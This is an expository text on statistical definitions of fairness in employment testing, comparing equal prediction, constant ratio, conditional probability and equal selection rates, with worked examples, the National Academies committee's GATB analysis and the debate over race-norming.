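A test score is often only weak evidence of ability. A hiring procedure is hard to defend if applicants from one group are several times as likely to be hired as applicants from another who would do the job equally well. A single cutoff produces this disparity in Case B, the hypothetical pool of 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 jobs. The employer hires about 73 of the 200 able majority applicants (37 percent) and about 3 of the 31 able minority applicants (10 percent).

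Cole argued that applicants who would succeed if selected deserve a guarantee of fairness. She granted that an employer that invests heavily in each recruit will want the safest choices. Where the investment is not prohibitive, she expected many people to put the applicant's rights first, and she thought government agencies and public universities would find it especially hard to argue otherwise. The National Academies committee appealed to a similar ideal. According to *Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006), its report recognized ideas of equality beyond open competition, including the idea that people with "similar talents have similar life chances".

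The gap between Black and white workers is also much larger in test scores than in job performance. It is about one standard deviation on ability tests, while estimates for job performance run from about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. An employer that ranks applicants by test score therefore divides jobs between the groups more unequally than it would if it could rank them by actual performance.

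### Constant ratio and conditional probability

Let c₁ and c₂ be the two groups' cutoffs and Yₚ the pass mark. Thorndike's constant ratio requires

P₁(X > c₁) / P₂(X > c₂) = P₁(Y > Yₚ) / P₂(Y > Yₚ)

The left side compares the groups' selection rates, and the right side compares the shares of each group able to succeed. If 50 percent of one group and 80 percent of another could succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

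Cole's conditional probability requires

P₁(X > c₁ | Y > Yₚ) = P₂(X > c₂ | Y > Yₚ)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Among applicants who could succeed, the same proportion must clear the cutoff in each group. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt and colleagues called this condition equality of opportunity. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it is equivalent to the definition Cole had published in 1973.

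The constant ratio and conditional probability definitions differ in how they count people who are hired and then fail. The first divides the number of people hired from a group by the number in that group who could succeed. The second uses the same denominator but counts only the successful hires. An employer can therefore satisfy the constant ratio definition by hiring the right number of minority applicants, even if many of them fail.

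| Case B | Equal prediction | Constant ratio | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority cutoff | 0.71 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Majority cutoff | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Minority applicants hired, of 100 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Majority applicants hired, of 400 | 96 | 87 | 84 |
| Able minority applicants' chance of a job | 10% | 27% | 32% |
| Able majority applicants' chance of a job | 37% | 34% | 32% |

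Under the constant ratio rule, the employer hires 43 people for every 100 able applicants in each group. A larger share of the minority hires fail, so an able minority applicant is still less likely to be hired than an able majority applicant. Cole's rule makes their chances equal.

Darlington's algebra can also be used to compare the gaps in test scores that the definitions allow between two groups. If the groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations in performance and the validity is .3, equal prediction allows a gap of a full standard deviation. Thorndike's constant ratio allows 0.3, the same as the gap in performance. Another of Darlington's definitions, which Cole identified with her own, allows only 0.09. Darlington described Thorndike's position as a midpoint between the other two and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

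Cole's rule also reverses the treatment of a group whose performance the test predicts poorly. In the earlier example of two equally able groups, equal prediction led the employer to hire 21 percent of the majority and 2 percent of the minority. If success means performing at or above the average, and the majority cutoff stays at 0.8, Cole's rule lowers the minority cutoff from 2 to about 0.6. The employer then hires 28 percent of the minority, more than of the majority, because the test is so bad at identifying able minority applicants. About 40 percent of the minority hires would fail, compared with 22 percent of the majority hires. Cole accepted this consequence because it gives the employer a reason to find a better test.

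### Why an unbiased test rejects able applicants unequally

A test with no predictive bias can still leave able applicants with very different chances, as Case B shows. Performance there is the sum of a forecast and everything the test misses:

Y = 0.5X + E

E might include experience, reliability or a good supervisor. Because the test predicts equally well for both groups, E follows the same pattern in each group at every score.

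An applicant with a low score can still reach the pass mark if E is high enough. Minority applicants score lower on average, so those who reach the pass mark more often do so because of E. The employer can see X but not E when it hires. Able majority applicants average 0.40 on X and able minority applicants average −0.43, so a common cutoff of 0.71 is much harder for able minority applicants to meet.

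Minority applicants score 0.75 lower than majority applicants who would perform at the same level, as calculated earlier for Case B, and this accounts for most of the 0.83 difference. The other 0.08 arises because the able majority applicants are, on average, slightly better workers, with a smaller share who would only just pass.

Differences of this second kind would remain even if people of equal ability had the same expected score in both groups. Suppose a test passes 40 percent of people who are barely able to do the job and 80 percent of those who are highly able, in both groups. If half of the able people in one group are highly able, 60 percent of its able people pass. If only a quarter are highly able in the other group, 50 percent pass. Borsboom and colleagues attribute the effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes when the subgroups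 are combined. Several colleagues they asked had expected a test that measures both groups alike to be equally accurate in both.

### Opposite verdicts on the carpenters

The National Academies committee's counts for 91 white and 45 Black carpenters give four error rates, depending on which carpenters are in the denominator.

| Share of carpenters | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 15% (11 of 71) | 50% (8 of 16) |
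| Poor workers who passed the test | 45% (9 of 20) | 17% (5 of 29) |
| Carpenters who passed but were poor workers | 13% (9 of 69) | 38% (5 of 13) |
| Carpenters who failed but were good workers | 50% (11 of 22) | 25% (8 of 32) |

The top two rows compare carpenters with the same job performance, and both suggest that the test favors white carpenters. A good Black carpenter was more than three times as likely to fail as a good white one, while a poor white carpenter was more than twice as likely to pass as a poor Black one. The bottom two rows compare carpenters with the same test result, and both suggest that the test favors Black carpenters. A Black carpenter who passed was more likely to be a poor worker than a white carpenter who passed, and a Black carpenter who failed was less likely to be a good worker than a white carpenter who failed. Overall accuracy was similar: the test classified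 78 percent of white and 71 percent of Black carpenters correctly.

Even experts can confuse these comparisons. Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law analyzed data on the test from 47 jobs and found that it would have screened out many more of the successful Black workers. He said that relying on such tests could be justified only as "an affirmative-action program for whites". He also concluded that the tests underpredict Black workers' performance, but this does not follow from his finding, and the National Academies committee corrected him.

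The committee's study director, Alexandra Wigdor, made a similar slip when she testified to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights in June 1989. She said that, among applicants who fail the test, a larger proportion of Black applicants than white applicants could do well on the job. Among the carpenters who failed, however, the white carpenters were more often good workers. Her argument needed a different claim, that a larger proportion of able Black workers than able white workers fail the test.

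The same reversal can occur with regression lines. Borsboom and colleagues note that a test can look biased against the majority when researchers predict performance from scores, and against the minority when they predict scores from performance.

An employer deciding whom to hire knows applicants' scores but not how well they would perform, so only the bottom two rows describe a choice it faces. But the top row shows what happens to applicants who could do the work, and half of the good Black carpenters would not have been hired.

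In these data, the shortfall in Black carpenters passing is smaller under Thorndike's constant ratio rule than under Cole's conditional probability rule. For every 100 good workers in each group, 97 white carpenters and 81 Black carpenters passed, counting both good and poor workers. Passing two or three more Black carpenters would satisfy Thorndike's rule, whether or not they were good workers. Cole's rule would require five or six more good Black carpenters to pass, and the employer could pass them only by lowering the cutoff for poor workers too.

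### The committee's performance-based adjustment

The committee concluded that if the test is used fairly, its errors should not fall more heavily on groups already burdened by past and present discrimination. One of the committee's remedies was to adjust scores so that people who perform equally well on the job have the same distribution of scores in every group.

The size of the adjustment follows from the regression lines. Let m be the gap between the groups' average test scores and r the validity. If one regression line fits both groups and each measure has a standard deviation of 1 in both, the performance gap is rm. The expected score of someone who performs at level Y is then

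majority: rY

minority: −m + r(Y + rm) = rY − (1 − r²)m

Minority workers therefore score (1 − r²)m lower than majority workers who perform equally well, and the committee would add that amount to every minority score. At a validity of .3, the adjustment removes 91 percent of the gap (1 − .09), so a difference of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.09 standard deviations. It removes 96 percent at a validity of .2 and 84 percent at .4, and it would be zero for a perfect test.

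The committee wanted a performance-based adjustment that matched the error in the test, so that qualified people in every group would have the same chance. Wigdor stressed that it had not recommended referring each group in proportion to its numbers. In practice, the distinction hardly mattered, because within-group scoring, which ranks applicants only against their own group, removes the whole gap, and the committee considered it virtually identical to the performance-based method at the validities it had found. The committee slightly preferred within-group scoring because it was easier to use. The performance-based method needs an estimate of validity for each job, and an estimate that is too high makes the adjustment too small.

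The committee also slightly overstated what its method achieves when it wrote that once equal performers have the same distribution of scores, ranking by score will select the same proportion of good workers from each group. This is true of workers at any one level of performance, but not of all good workers combined, because the higher-scoring group's good workers are better on average. In Case B, the adjustment adds 0.75 to each minority applicant's score, and the employer hires about 15 minority applicants. Able minority applicants then have a 30 percent chance of a job and able majority applicants a 33 percent chance, so the adjustment nearly satisfies Cole's rule.

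After the adjustment, equal scores no longer predict equal performance. At a validity of .3 and a score gap of one standard deviation, a minority applicant's predicted performance is 0.27 standard deviations lower (.3 × .91) than that of a majority applicant with the same adjusted score. An employer that assumed equal adjusted scores predicted equal performance would overpredict every minority applicant's performance by that amount, relative to the majority's.

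### Petersen and Novick's mirror images

Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued in 1976 that these rules contradict themselves. If able applicants should have equal chances of being hired, it seems unable applicants should have equal chances of being rejected. If hires should be in proportion to the number of able people in each group, rejections should be in proportion to the number of unable people. In general, one pair of cutoffs cannot satisfy both a hiring rule and the matching rejection rule. An employer that adopts one must explain why it ignores the other.

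The objection seriously undermines the constant ratio. In Case B, the constant ratio calls for 13 minority hires. The employer rejects 400 applicants in total, and of the roughly 269 applicants unable to succeed, 69 belong to the minority group. Rejecting people in that same proportion would require rejecting 103 minority applicants, but only 100 applied, so even hiring none of them would not be enough. Thorndike's idea of matching shares gives no reason to match hires instead of rejections.

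Cole's conditional probability cutoffs do much better in Case B. In both groups, able applicants have a 32 percent chance of a job and unable applicants have a chance of about 9 percent. The cutoffs therefore also nearly satisfy the mirror-image rule, which requires equal chances for unable applicants. With the single cutoff, unable applicants had an 11 percent chance in the majority group and a 2 percent chance in the minority group. Lowering the minority cutoff reduces the inequality among both able and unable applicants.

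They do not always agree so well. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), Gottfredson used the carpenter data to simulate the effect of adjusting scores. She raised the Black carpenters' scores by 1.05 standard deviations, the performance-based adjustment for a validity of .4 and the unusually large score gap in this sample. The number of good Black carpenters who passed rose from 8 to 14 of 16, close to the white rate. But the number of poor Black carpenters who passed rose from 5 to 17 of 29, or 59 percent, compared with 45 percent of the poor white carpenters. This reversed the inequality among poor workers, and more than half of the Black carpenters who passed were now poor workers.

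These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The adjusted results come from a simulation based on 45 people, and the adjustment raises the total number of carpenters who pass from 82 to 100. An employer with a fixed number of jobs would have to raise the cutoff for everyone, which would exclude some of the poor performers again. Still, Gottfredson was right that the committee had emphasized the able workers who would pass because of the adjustment and had paid little attention to the poor performers who would pass with them.

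Cole's defenders also have a reason to treat able and unable applicants differently. A rejected able applicant loses a job that he or she would have done well. An unable applicant has no comparable claim to the job, so unequal chances among unable applicants are less of an injustice. Hardt and colleagues called the rule for able applicants "equality of opportunity" and the requirement that the rules for able and unable applicants both hold "equalized odds". Petersen and Novick had already considered the combined rule in 1976. Their objection shows that the conditional probability rule is an incomplete account of fairness, but not that it is incoherent.

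### Where success begins

Both Thorndike's and Cole's definitions depend on a pass mark, which can be as arbitrary as the one for the carpenters. Critics complained that moving the pass mark changes how unfair a test appears. In Case B, under a single cutoff, able majority applicants are 3.5 times as likely to be hired as able minority applicants. The ratio rises to 4.5 if the pass mark is one standard deviation lower and falls to 2.6 if it is one standard deviation higher.

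The constant ratio is easy to manipulate because its results depend heavily on an arbitrary pass mark. In Case B, raising the pass mark from one standard deviation below the majority's average to one above cuts the number of minority hires from 17 to about 10, so an employer could favor either group by redefining success. Under conditional probability, the same change cuts the number only from 18 to 16. Under the performance-based adjustment, the number does not change at all, because the formula contains no pass mark.

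A related objection is that using a pass mark means treating everyone above it as equally good. Gottfredson pointed out that good white workers tend to outperform good Black workers, so the committee was wrong to call the two groups of good workers equally able. In Case B, the able majority applicants would perform 0.80 standard deviations above the majority average, and the able minority applicants 0.64 above it. The criticism is correct but has little effect on the result. Matching applicants at each exact level of performance, as the committee's formula does, reduces the number of minority applicants hired from 16 to about 15.

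Employers also have trouble estimating how many applicants could do the job, because they must extrapolate from their current workers, whom they have already selected. If supervisors underrate Black workers, an employer using the constant ratio will underestimate how many Black applicants could do the job and hire too few of them.

### Whether the committee presented politics as science

Gottfredson's most serious charge was that the committee had presented a political decision as a technical one. It had written that the unequal burden of selection errors "provides scientific grounds for the adjustment of minority scores". In her view, science gave no reason to prefer the comparison among good workers to the comparison among people who passed the test, and the committee had chosen the error rates that supported racial preferences.

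Gottfredson was right about the phrase "scientific grounds". Statistics can show that able Black workers are more likely to fail the test. They can also be used to calculate the adjustment that would equalize these workers' scores with those of white workers who perform equally well, but they cannot establish that an employer ought to make it. Elsewhere in its report, however, the committee acknowledged that psychometrics alone could not settle the fair use of the test, and it openly gave a moral reason for its own answer, the burden of past and present discrimination. Gottfredson called that reason morally charged and lacking in evidence.

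The charge applies equally to the other side. Gottfredson was right that predicting job performance from scores is the normal concern of personnel selection, but that does not make a hiring policy based on it fair. She also noted that the profession's testing standards treat bias as a technical matter and fairness as a social and political one. On that view, neither ranking applicants by unadjusted score nor adjusting the scores can be called the scientific choice.

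Gottfredson also accused the committee of understating the test's validity and so making the adjustment larger. Even if she was right, correcting the validity would change the adjustment little. Research for the Department of Labor had put the validity at about .5, and at that level the formula would still remove 75 percent of the gap.

Her complaint about who receives the adjustment is harder to answer. Low scorers of every race are more likely to be wrongly rejected, yet the committee would have raised the scores of only Black and Hispanic applicants, and of all of them. A low-scoring white applicant who could do the job would get no help. The committee would reply that prediction errors burden some groups more than others, and that these groups have suffered discrimination. That justifies helping the group, but it gives the white applicant little reason to accept being rejected.

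The same difficulty arises when two individual applicants compete. With Cole's cutoffs in Case B, the employer rejects a majority applicant who scores 0.80 and has a 68 percent chance of success, but hires a minority applicant who scores 0 and has a 50 percent chance. Compared with a single cutoff, 12 majority applicants lose their places to 12 minority applicants. About eight of the 12 majority applicants would have succeeded, compared with about seven of the minority applicants who replace them. So a rule meant to protect able applicants slightly reduces the number of able applicants who get jobs, though it spreads those jobs more evenly between the groups. Whether that justifies the loss depends on how much weight group equality deserves against the claims of the eight able majority applicants who lose their places. In 1991, Congress sided with the critics and banned score adjustments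 by race.

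## Fairness as equal selection rates

An employer satisfies equal selection rates when it hires the same share of applicants from every group:

P₁(X > c₁) = P₂(X > c₂)

Unlike the other four definitions, this one does not refer to job performance. In Case B, the employer hires 20 percent of each group, including 20 minority applicants, compared with 16 under conditional probability and 4 under a single cutoff. The minority cutoff falls to −0.16 and the majority cutoff rises to 0.84.

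One of Darlington's 1971 definitions was a version of this rule, the "starkly simple" requirement that test scores not correlate with group membership. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, he introduced it without dwelling on it, and machine-learning researchers now call it demographic parity.

### The case for equal rates

Supporters of equal selection rates reject the other definitions' premise that jobs should be divided up by actual or predicted performance. They argue that when a country keeps a group out of good schools and skilled trades for generations, the exclusion lowers what many of its members can do at work as well as their test scores. Even a perfect test would then measure the effects of that exclusion, and an employer that hired by it would further disadvantage the people harmed. President Lyndon Johnson made this point at Howard University in 1965, when he said it was not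 completely fair to free someone who had been "hobbled by chains" for years, bring him to the starting line of a race and tell him to compete.

A related argument is that equal rates approximate the hiring that would have occurred without discrimination. In 1977 the Supreme Court wrote that nondiscriminatory hiring should ordinarily, in time, produce a workforce roughly representative of the community. The National Academies committee objected that this assumes groups have similar abilities and preparation, whereas studies find substantial differences, as one would expect after centuries of disadvantage. The committee's objection is sound for unbiased hiring today, but it doesn't rebut the claim that a fairer history would have led to roughly equal rates.

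Jobs also bring income, training and social standing, so they are more than a reward for productivity. Some writers of the 1960s and 1970s, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, argued that equal opportunity should promote the self-respect of all members of society. They accepted merit as one ground among others for distributing advantages. Governments already act on other grounds when they give veterans preference in civil service hiring. The US Employment Service also gave veterans priority in its referrals.

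The rule is practical because it needs no trusted measure of performance. Researchers still disagree about whether supervisors underrate Black workers, and a study to validate a test could cost an employer hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anyone can check whether selection rates are equal by counting applicants and hires, and an employer cannot change the result by changing the level of performance that counts as success.

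The rule constrains only the share of each group that is hired. An employer could choose its majority hires by test and its minority hires by lottery and still comply. The minority hires would then perform worse than if they had also been chosen by test, and the employer might blame the group rather than its own careless selection.

### Equal rates and population quotas

The word "quota" covers more than equal selection rates. Cole applied it to any proportion fixed in advance by a judgment about fairness, such as half men and half women, or a workforce that matches the population. A quota tied to population share can require very unequal selection rates.

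Minority applicants make up 20 percent of the pool in Case B. Suppose the minority group makes up 30 percent of the local population, and the employer reserves 30 of the 100 jobs for it. The employer then hires 30 percent of the minority applicants and 17.5 percent of the majority applicants. If the group makes up only 10 percent of the population, a matching quota reserves 10 jobs for it, and the employer hires 10 percent of the minority applicants and 22.5 percent of the majority applicants.

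Whether an employer's hires should be compared with its applicants or with the population depends on why some people did not apply. If an employer's reputation for discrimination has kept minority workers away, equal selection rates among applicants do not address that problem, while a population quota gives the employer a reason to recruit. If few members of the group hold a license that the job requires, a population quota forces the employer to accept a much larger share of a small pool.

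### Darlington's bonus

Darlington rejected all four of the statistical definitions he had described. He proposed that selectors instead decide how much performance they would give up to hire a minority applicant, and build that amount into the ranking. In Cole's notation, C is 0 for a minority applicant and 1 for a majority applicant, and the employer ranks everyone by the forecast of

Y − kC

Subtracting k from each majority applicant's forecast has the same effect as adding k to each minority applicant's. If k is 0.5, the employer values a minority hire as much as a majority hire who performs half a standard deviation better.

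In Case B, both groups have the forecast 0.5X before the adjustment. Applicants at the two cutoffs must be equally desirable, so

0.5X₁ = 0.5X₂ − k

and the cutoffs differ by 2k. With k at 0.5 they differ by one standard deviation, which is exactly the gap between the groups' average scores, and the employer hires 20 percent of each group. The match is a feature of this pool. In Cole's Case A, where the groups perform equally well but the minority group scores lower, the same bonus leads the employer to hire 46 percent of the minority applicants and 13.6 percent of the majority. With a bonus, the employer fixes the price it will pay and accepts whatever numbers result. With a quota, it fixes the numbers and accepts whatever price results.

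Darlington wanted public discussion to replace "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality". He separated two questions that a definition of fairness combines. The first is how much performance to trade for minority hiring, a policy question on which psychologists have no special authority, and the second is the factual question of how well a test predicts the adjusted criterion, which research can answer.

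He had good reason to call this more candid, because every definition that lowers the minority cutoff in Case B amounts to a bonus, whether or not the employer admits it. Since the slope is 0.5, the bonus is half the distance between the cutoffs.

| Definition applied to Case B | Minority applicants hired, of 100 | Implied bonus, in standard deviations of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction or equal risk | 4 | 0 |
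| Constant ratio | 13 | 0.34 |
| Conditional probability | 16 | 0.42 |
| Equal selection rates | 20 | 0.50 |

An employer that adopts conditional probability acts, at the margin, as if it would give up 0.42 standard deviations of performance for a minority hire, though it never has to say so. The implied bonus also depends on the test, so it can change even when the employer's values do not. If the validity in Case B were 0.3 instead of 0.5, with the same gap in scores and one regression line for both groups, equal selection rates would imply a bonus of 0.3.

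Cole objected that both quotas and Darlington's bonus rest on favoritism decided in advance, and that concern for whom to select may displace concern for performance. She worried particularly about hiring large numbers of people who then fail. This criticism applies better to quotas than to Darlington's method, under which the employer hires a minority applicant over a majority applicant with a higher forecast only if the difference is less than k, so predicted performance always affects the decision.

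Nobody has a method for finding the right k, which is the weakness of the bonus. Darlington left it to subjective judgment, and an employer might not want to defend its number in public. Later researchers built his idea into formal decision theory. *The linear utility model for optimal selection* (Mellenbergh and van der Linden, 1981) gave procedures for finding the cutoffs that maximize expected utility across several groups, with or without quotas.

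### Hiring from the top within each group

After an employer decides how many people to hire from each group, it gets the best expected performance by taking the highest scorers in each. It can do this by keeping separate lists, converting scores to percentiles within each group, or adding the gap between the group averages to every minority score. Gottfredson, who opposed adjusting scores by race, acknowledged that ranking people within their own group reduces predictive validity less than any other race-conscious way to reach parity.

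Adding a constant equalizes selection rates only if scores are equally spread in each group. In the National Academies committee's 72 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, the standard deviation of minority workers' scores was typically 0.9 times the majority's. The committee calculated that if 20 percent of the majority qualified, adding the whole gap in averages to minority scores would qualify 18 percent of the minority. Percentiles correct for the difference in spread as well as the difference in averages.

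Another approach is to change the test so that the groups score alike and one cutoff is enough. Five Black applicants who had failed the Illinois insurance licensing examination in 1976 took part in a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company, which ended in a settlement. Under the settlement, test writers would prefer questions that at least 40 percent of examinees answered correctly and on which the Black and white success rates differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. A member of the National Academies committee who also advised Illinois reported that the score gap shrank only modestly. The groups differ least on very easy and very hard questions, and the 40 percent rule excluded the hard ones. Dropping questions of medium difficulty also tends to make a test less reliable and less predictive for applicants of every race.

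### Within-group scoring at the Employment Service

The largest American experiment with equal selection rates took place in public employment offices. For decades these offices had rarely used the aptitude test to choose whom to refer to employers. By 1980 the US Employment Service had concluded from new research that the test could predict performance in nearly all jobs. But Black applicants scored well below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants fell about halfway between. Gottfredson says the agency feared that these gaps would deter most employers from using the test. It reasoned that employers who wanted racial balance would lose less productivity by using adjusted scores than by keeping cruder methods.

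State offices began using the new system in 1981. They combined an applicant's cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. They converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's group, which was Black, Hispanic or "other" (mainly white and Asian applicants), and then referred applicants to employers in order of percentile. For one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th.

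The size of the adjustment depended on the job. A table published with the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* in June 1991 shows that the same raw score put Black, Hispanic and other applicants at the 87th, 74th and 47th percentiles in a job family that included accountants, nurses and engineers. For helpers in agriculture and manufacturing, the percentiles were 59, 41 and 42, so the conversion gave Hispanic applicants no advantage in those jobs.

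The percentiles came from national samples of workers, who differed from the applicants for any particular job. The committee tried the rule on the workers in its 72 studies, using a cutoff that would accept half of the nonminority workers in each study. The rule accepted a median of 55 percent of the minority workers, with wide variation between jobs. The committee wanted separate norms for smaller clusters of similar jobs and an adjustment based on the average gap among applicants for the same job.

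More seriously, applicants did not know how the offices had calculated their scores. In December 1989 a man named Holman took the test at the Virginia Employment Commission after applying for a job with the James River Corporation. According to a handout quoted in Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a score of 50 would mean "you scored higher than 49 percent of the people nationwide". In fact, the percentile compared him only with people in his own racial category. The committee called it deceptive not to tell applicants this.

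According to the committee, employers received an explanation of the method but were not given the conversion tables or told each applicant's group. They could easily have assumed that two applicants with the same percentile had earned the same raw score. But for one job family, a percentile of 70 represented a raw score of 283 for a Black applicant and 327 for a white applicant.

The committee instead proposed giving employers each applicant's percentile within a named comparison group and chance of being a better-than-average worker. In its example, a Black applicant at the 84th percentile of the Black group had a 50 percent chance, and a white applicant at the 84th percentile of the "other" group had a 60 percent chance. An employer could then see both how an applicant ranked within a group and how much the preference might lower productivity, much as Darlington had wanted.

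In 1986 the Justice Department threatened to sue over the system, which it regarded as reverse discrimination. The Employment Service agreed to stop expanding the system until the committee reported. Agencies in more than 30 states were using such adjustments by 1991, when Congress banned them.

### A low cutoff and random choice

Before within-group scoring, employment offices could set a low minimum test score and refer people at random from those who passed. This applies the same rule to applicants of every race, and it narrows the gap in selection rates because most people in both groups pass.

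If the employer in Case B sets the minimum at −1, the minority average, half of the minority applicants and 84 percent of the majority applicants pass. If the employer then randomly picks 100 of the 387 who pass, it will hire about 13 minority applicants on average, three times as many as under a single high cutoff but well short of 20. An applicant who scored 2 has no better chance than one who scored −0.9, although the test predicts that the first would perform almost one and a half standard deviations better.

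The employer can narrow the gap further only by making the test matter even less. With a minimum of −2, the minority selection rate rises to 86 percent of the majority's, but 475 of the 500 applicants pass, so the employer is choosing almost entirely at random. The committee found that a low cutoff did worse than within-group scoring on both minority referrals and expected performance, though it has the advantage that nobody has to record an applicant's race.

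### Unequal treatment of individuals

Critics of equal selection rates object most strongly to the treatment of applicants who lose places. In Case B, 16 majority applicants lose places they would have had under a single cutoff, four more than under Cole's rule. These applicants may never have discriminated against anyone. Opponents also argued that the law should be color-blind, because its failure to treat people as equals had allowed slavery and segregation.

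Burke Marshall, who headed the Justice Department's civil rights division in the 1960s, replied that discrimination had harmed Black Americans as a people, so a remedy could not be limited to individuals who proved their own injury. He cited the Supreme Court's order to dismantle a whole system of segregated schools, which makes little sense as relief for one pupil. He and others distinguished racial classifications that exclude a group from those that bring it into the mainstream.

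This justifies a remedy for the group better than it justifies who gains and who loses within each group. The majority applicants who lose their places are those just above the old cutoff, while the strongest lose nothing. The minority applicants who gain are the higher scorers in their group, who may have suffered least from past exclusion. The choice of groups is also debatable. The Employment Service ranked Asian and white applicants together, although many Asian Americans had faced discrimination too.

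To spare majority applicants, the committee proposed that employment offices refer everyone who qualified by either raw score or within-group percentile. In its example, an employer with two openings asks to see four people. An office using raw scores would refer three white applicants and one Black applicant, and one using within-group percentiles would refer one white applicant and three Black applicants. Under the combined rule, the office refers all six people who appear on either list. This works for referrals because an employer can interview more people, but it only postpones the conflict over hiring, since the employer still has just two jobs to fill.

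### Stigma and performance

Evan Kemp, the chairman of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, called the adjusted scores "condescending and inequitable". Many people share the worry that a preference marks its beneficiaries as less able, even those who would have been hired without it. Supporters answered that discrimination against Black people insults them because it treats them as lesser members of society, whereas a preference meant to include them does not. That is a reasonable reply about what a policy expresses, but coworkers may still draw conclusions about the abilities of the people hired.

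Unadjusted scores can stigmatize people too. An applicant at the 16th percentile looks unqualified, but if the test has a validity of .3, that applicant has a 38 percent chance of being an above-average worker. The committee warned that reporting only overall percentiles could harm minority applicants by making weak evidence look strong.

Coworkers' conclusions would have some basis in fact. In Case B, equal selection rates produce minority hires with an average forecast of 0.20 and majority hires with an average of 0.70, because taking the top fifth of each group preserves the whole half-standard-deviation gap between the groups. Under a single cutoff, the gap among those hired is only 0.09, because everyone hired must meet the same standard. Under equal rates, about 59 percent of the minority hires would still succeed, compared with 78 percent of the majority hires. With a validity of 0.3,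 the gap in their forecasts would shrink to 0.30.

Equal selection rates can also overcorrect for the test's errors. In Case B, able minority applicants have a 38 percent chance of being hired, compared with 31 percent for able majority applicants. The committee acknowledged that within-group scoring would overcompensate if the aptitude test's validity were substantially higher than .3. With a perfect test, no able applicant would be rejected by mistake for a less able one, but the rule would still require a lower standard for the lower-scoring group. Its supporters would then have to argue that past exclusion or the social value of spreading jobs across groups, rather than the test's errors, justifies hiring people known to be less productive.

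## Effects on hiring and productivity in one round

An employer that lowers the cutoff for minority applicants hires more of them and usually gets a somewhat less productive workforce. Both effects can be calculated exactly for Case B, the pool of 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 jobs. Simulations and one large field study show how far the results apply to other tests, other applicants and real employers.

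### The five definitions on one applicant pool

De Corte and Lievens (2003), in *A practical procedure to estimate the quality and the adverse impact*, give a formula for the expected performance of the people an employer hires from a group:

average performance of hires = d + rλ

Here d is the average performance of all the group's applicants, r is the validity, and λ is the number of standard deviations by which the hires' average score exceeds their own group's average. If an employer takes the top 20 percent of a group, λ is 1.40. Under equal selection rates, the minority hires in Case B average −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.40 = 0.20, and the majority hires average 0.70. With 20 minority hires and 80 majority hires, the whole workforce averages 0.60.

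The right baseline is hiring at random, which would give the employer the average applicant, at −0.10. Selection utility is the improvement over that figure. The table shows the formula's results for the cutoffs that Cole calculated for each definition.

| Rule in Case B | Minority applicants hired, of 100 | Average performance of all hires | Hires who succeed, of 100 | Share of the gain over random hiring that is lost |
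|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction or equal risk | 4.4 | 0.64 | 76 | none |
| Constant ratio | 13.4 | 0.63 | 76 | 2% |
| Conditional probability | 16.4 | 0.62 | 75 | 4% |
| Equal selection rates | 20.0 | 0.60 | 74 | 6% |
| Random hiring | 20.0 | −0.10 | 46 | 100% |

Under equal selection rates, the employer hires more than four times as many minority applicants as under equal prediction. It keeps 94 percent of the test's value, and two more of its 100 hires fail.

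Productivity falls so little because the first changes barely affect it. Starting from a single cutoff, the employer can replace the weakest majority hire with the best minority applicant it rejected, whose forecast performance is almost the same. Each further swap lowers performance more, because the employer is turning away stronger majority applicants for weaker minority ones. By the time the selection rates are equal, the last swap loses half a standard deviation of performance. But the 16 swaps lose only 0.29 standard deviations on average, and they affect only 16 of the 100 jobs. Because each swap loses more than the one before, the total loss grows faster than the number of minority hires. The constant ratio adds 9 minority hires and gives up 2 percent of the gain, while equal selection rates add 16 and give up 6 percent.

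In Case B, the loss in performance also depends modestly on how selective the employer is. Equal selection rates lower average performance by 0.04 standard deviations if the employer hires one applicant in three and by 0.06 if it hires one in 20. As a share of the gain from testing, the loss falls slightly, from 7 to 5 percent, because a more selective employer gains more from the test. The National Academies committee thought the loss would depend heavily on selectivity. It called a similar loss trivial when an employer hires one applicant in three, but expected a much larger one with 10 or 20 good candidates for every opening.

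### Why the definitions fall in this order

Darlington's 1971 formulas explain the order of the rules in the table. They use three correlations, which Hutchinson and Mitchell restate in modern notation: between group membership and test score (r_GX), between group membership and performance (r_GY), and between score and performance (r_XY). Each definition allows a different correlation between group and score:

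- equal prediction: r_GX = r_GY / r_XY
- constant ratio: r_GX = r_GY
- conditional probability: r_GX = r_GY × r_XY
- equal selection rates: r_GX = 0

In the whole Case B pool, performance has a correlation of .20 with group membership and .53 with scores (r_XY). The second figure is slightly above the validity of .5 within each group because the groups differ in the same direction on both scores and performance. Equal prediction then allows a correlation between group and score of .20 / .53 = .37, which equals the correlation in Case B. The other definitions allow .20, .10 and 0. Since r_XY is below 1, dividing by it raises the permitted correlation and multiplying by it lowers the permitted correlation, so the definitions fall in the same order for any imperfect test on which one group does worse.

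An employer can lower the correlation by adding points to every minority score. In Case B, it would add nothing under equal prediction and hire about 4 minority applicants. It would add 0.50 under the constant ratio and hire about 10, add 0.75 under conditional probability and hire about 15, and add 1.00 under equal selection rates and hire about 20. The figures of 10 and 15 are lower than the 13 and 16 in the table because Darlington's versions count every level of performance, whereas Thorndike and Cole count only whether people reach a pass mark.

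With a perfect test, r_XY is 1 and the first three formulas give the same correlation, but equal selection rates still conflict with them if the groups differ in performance. If the groups perform equally, r_GY is 0 and all four formulas give 0, so the definitions no longer conflict.

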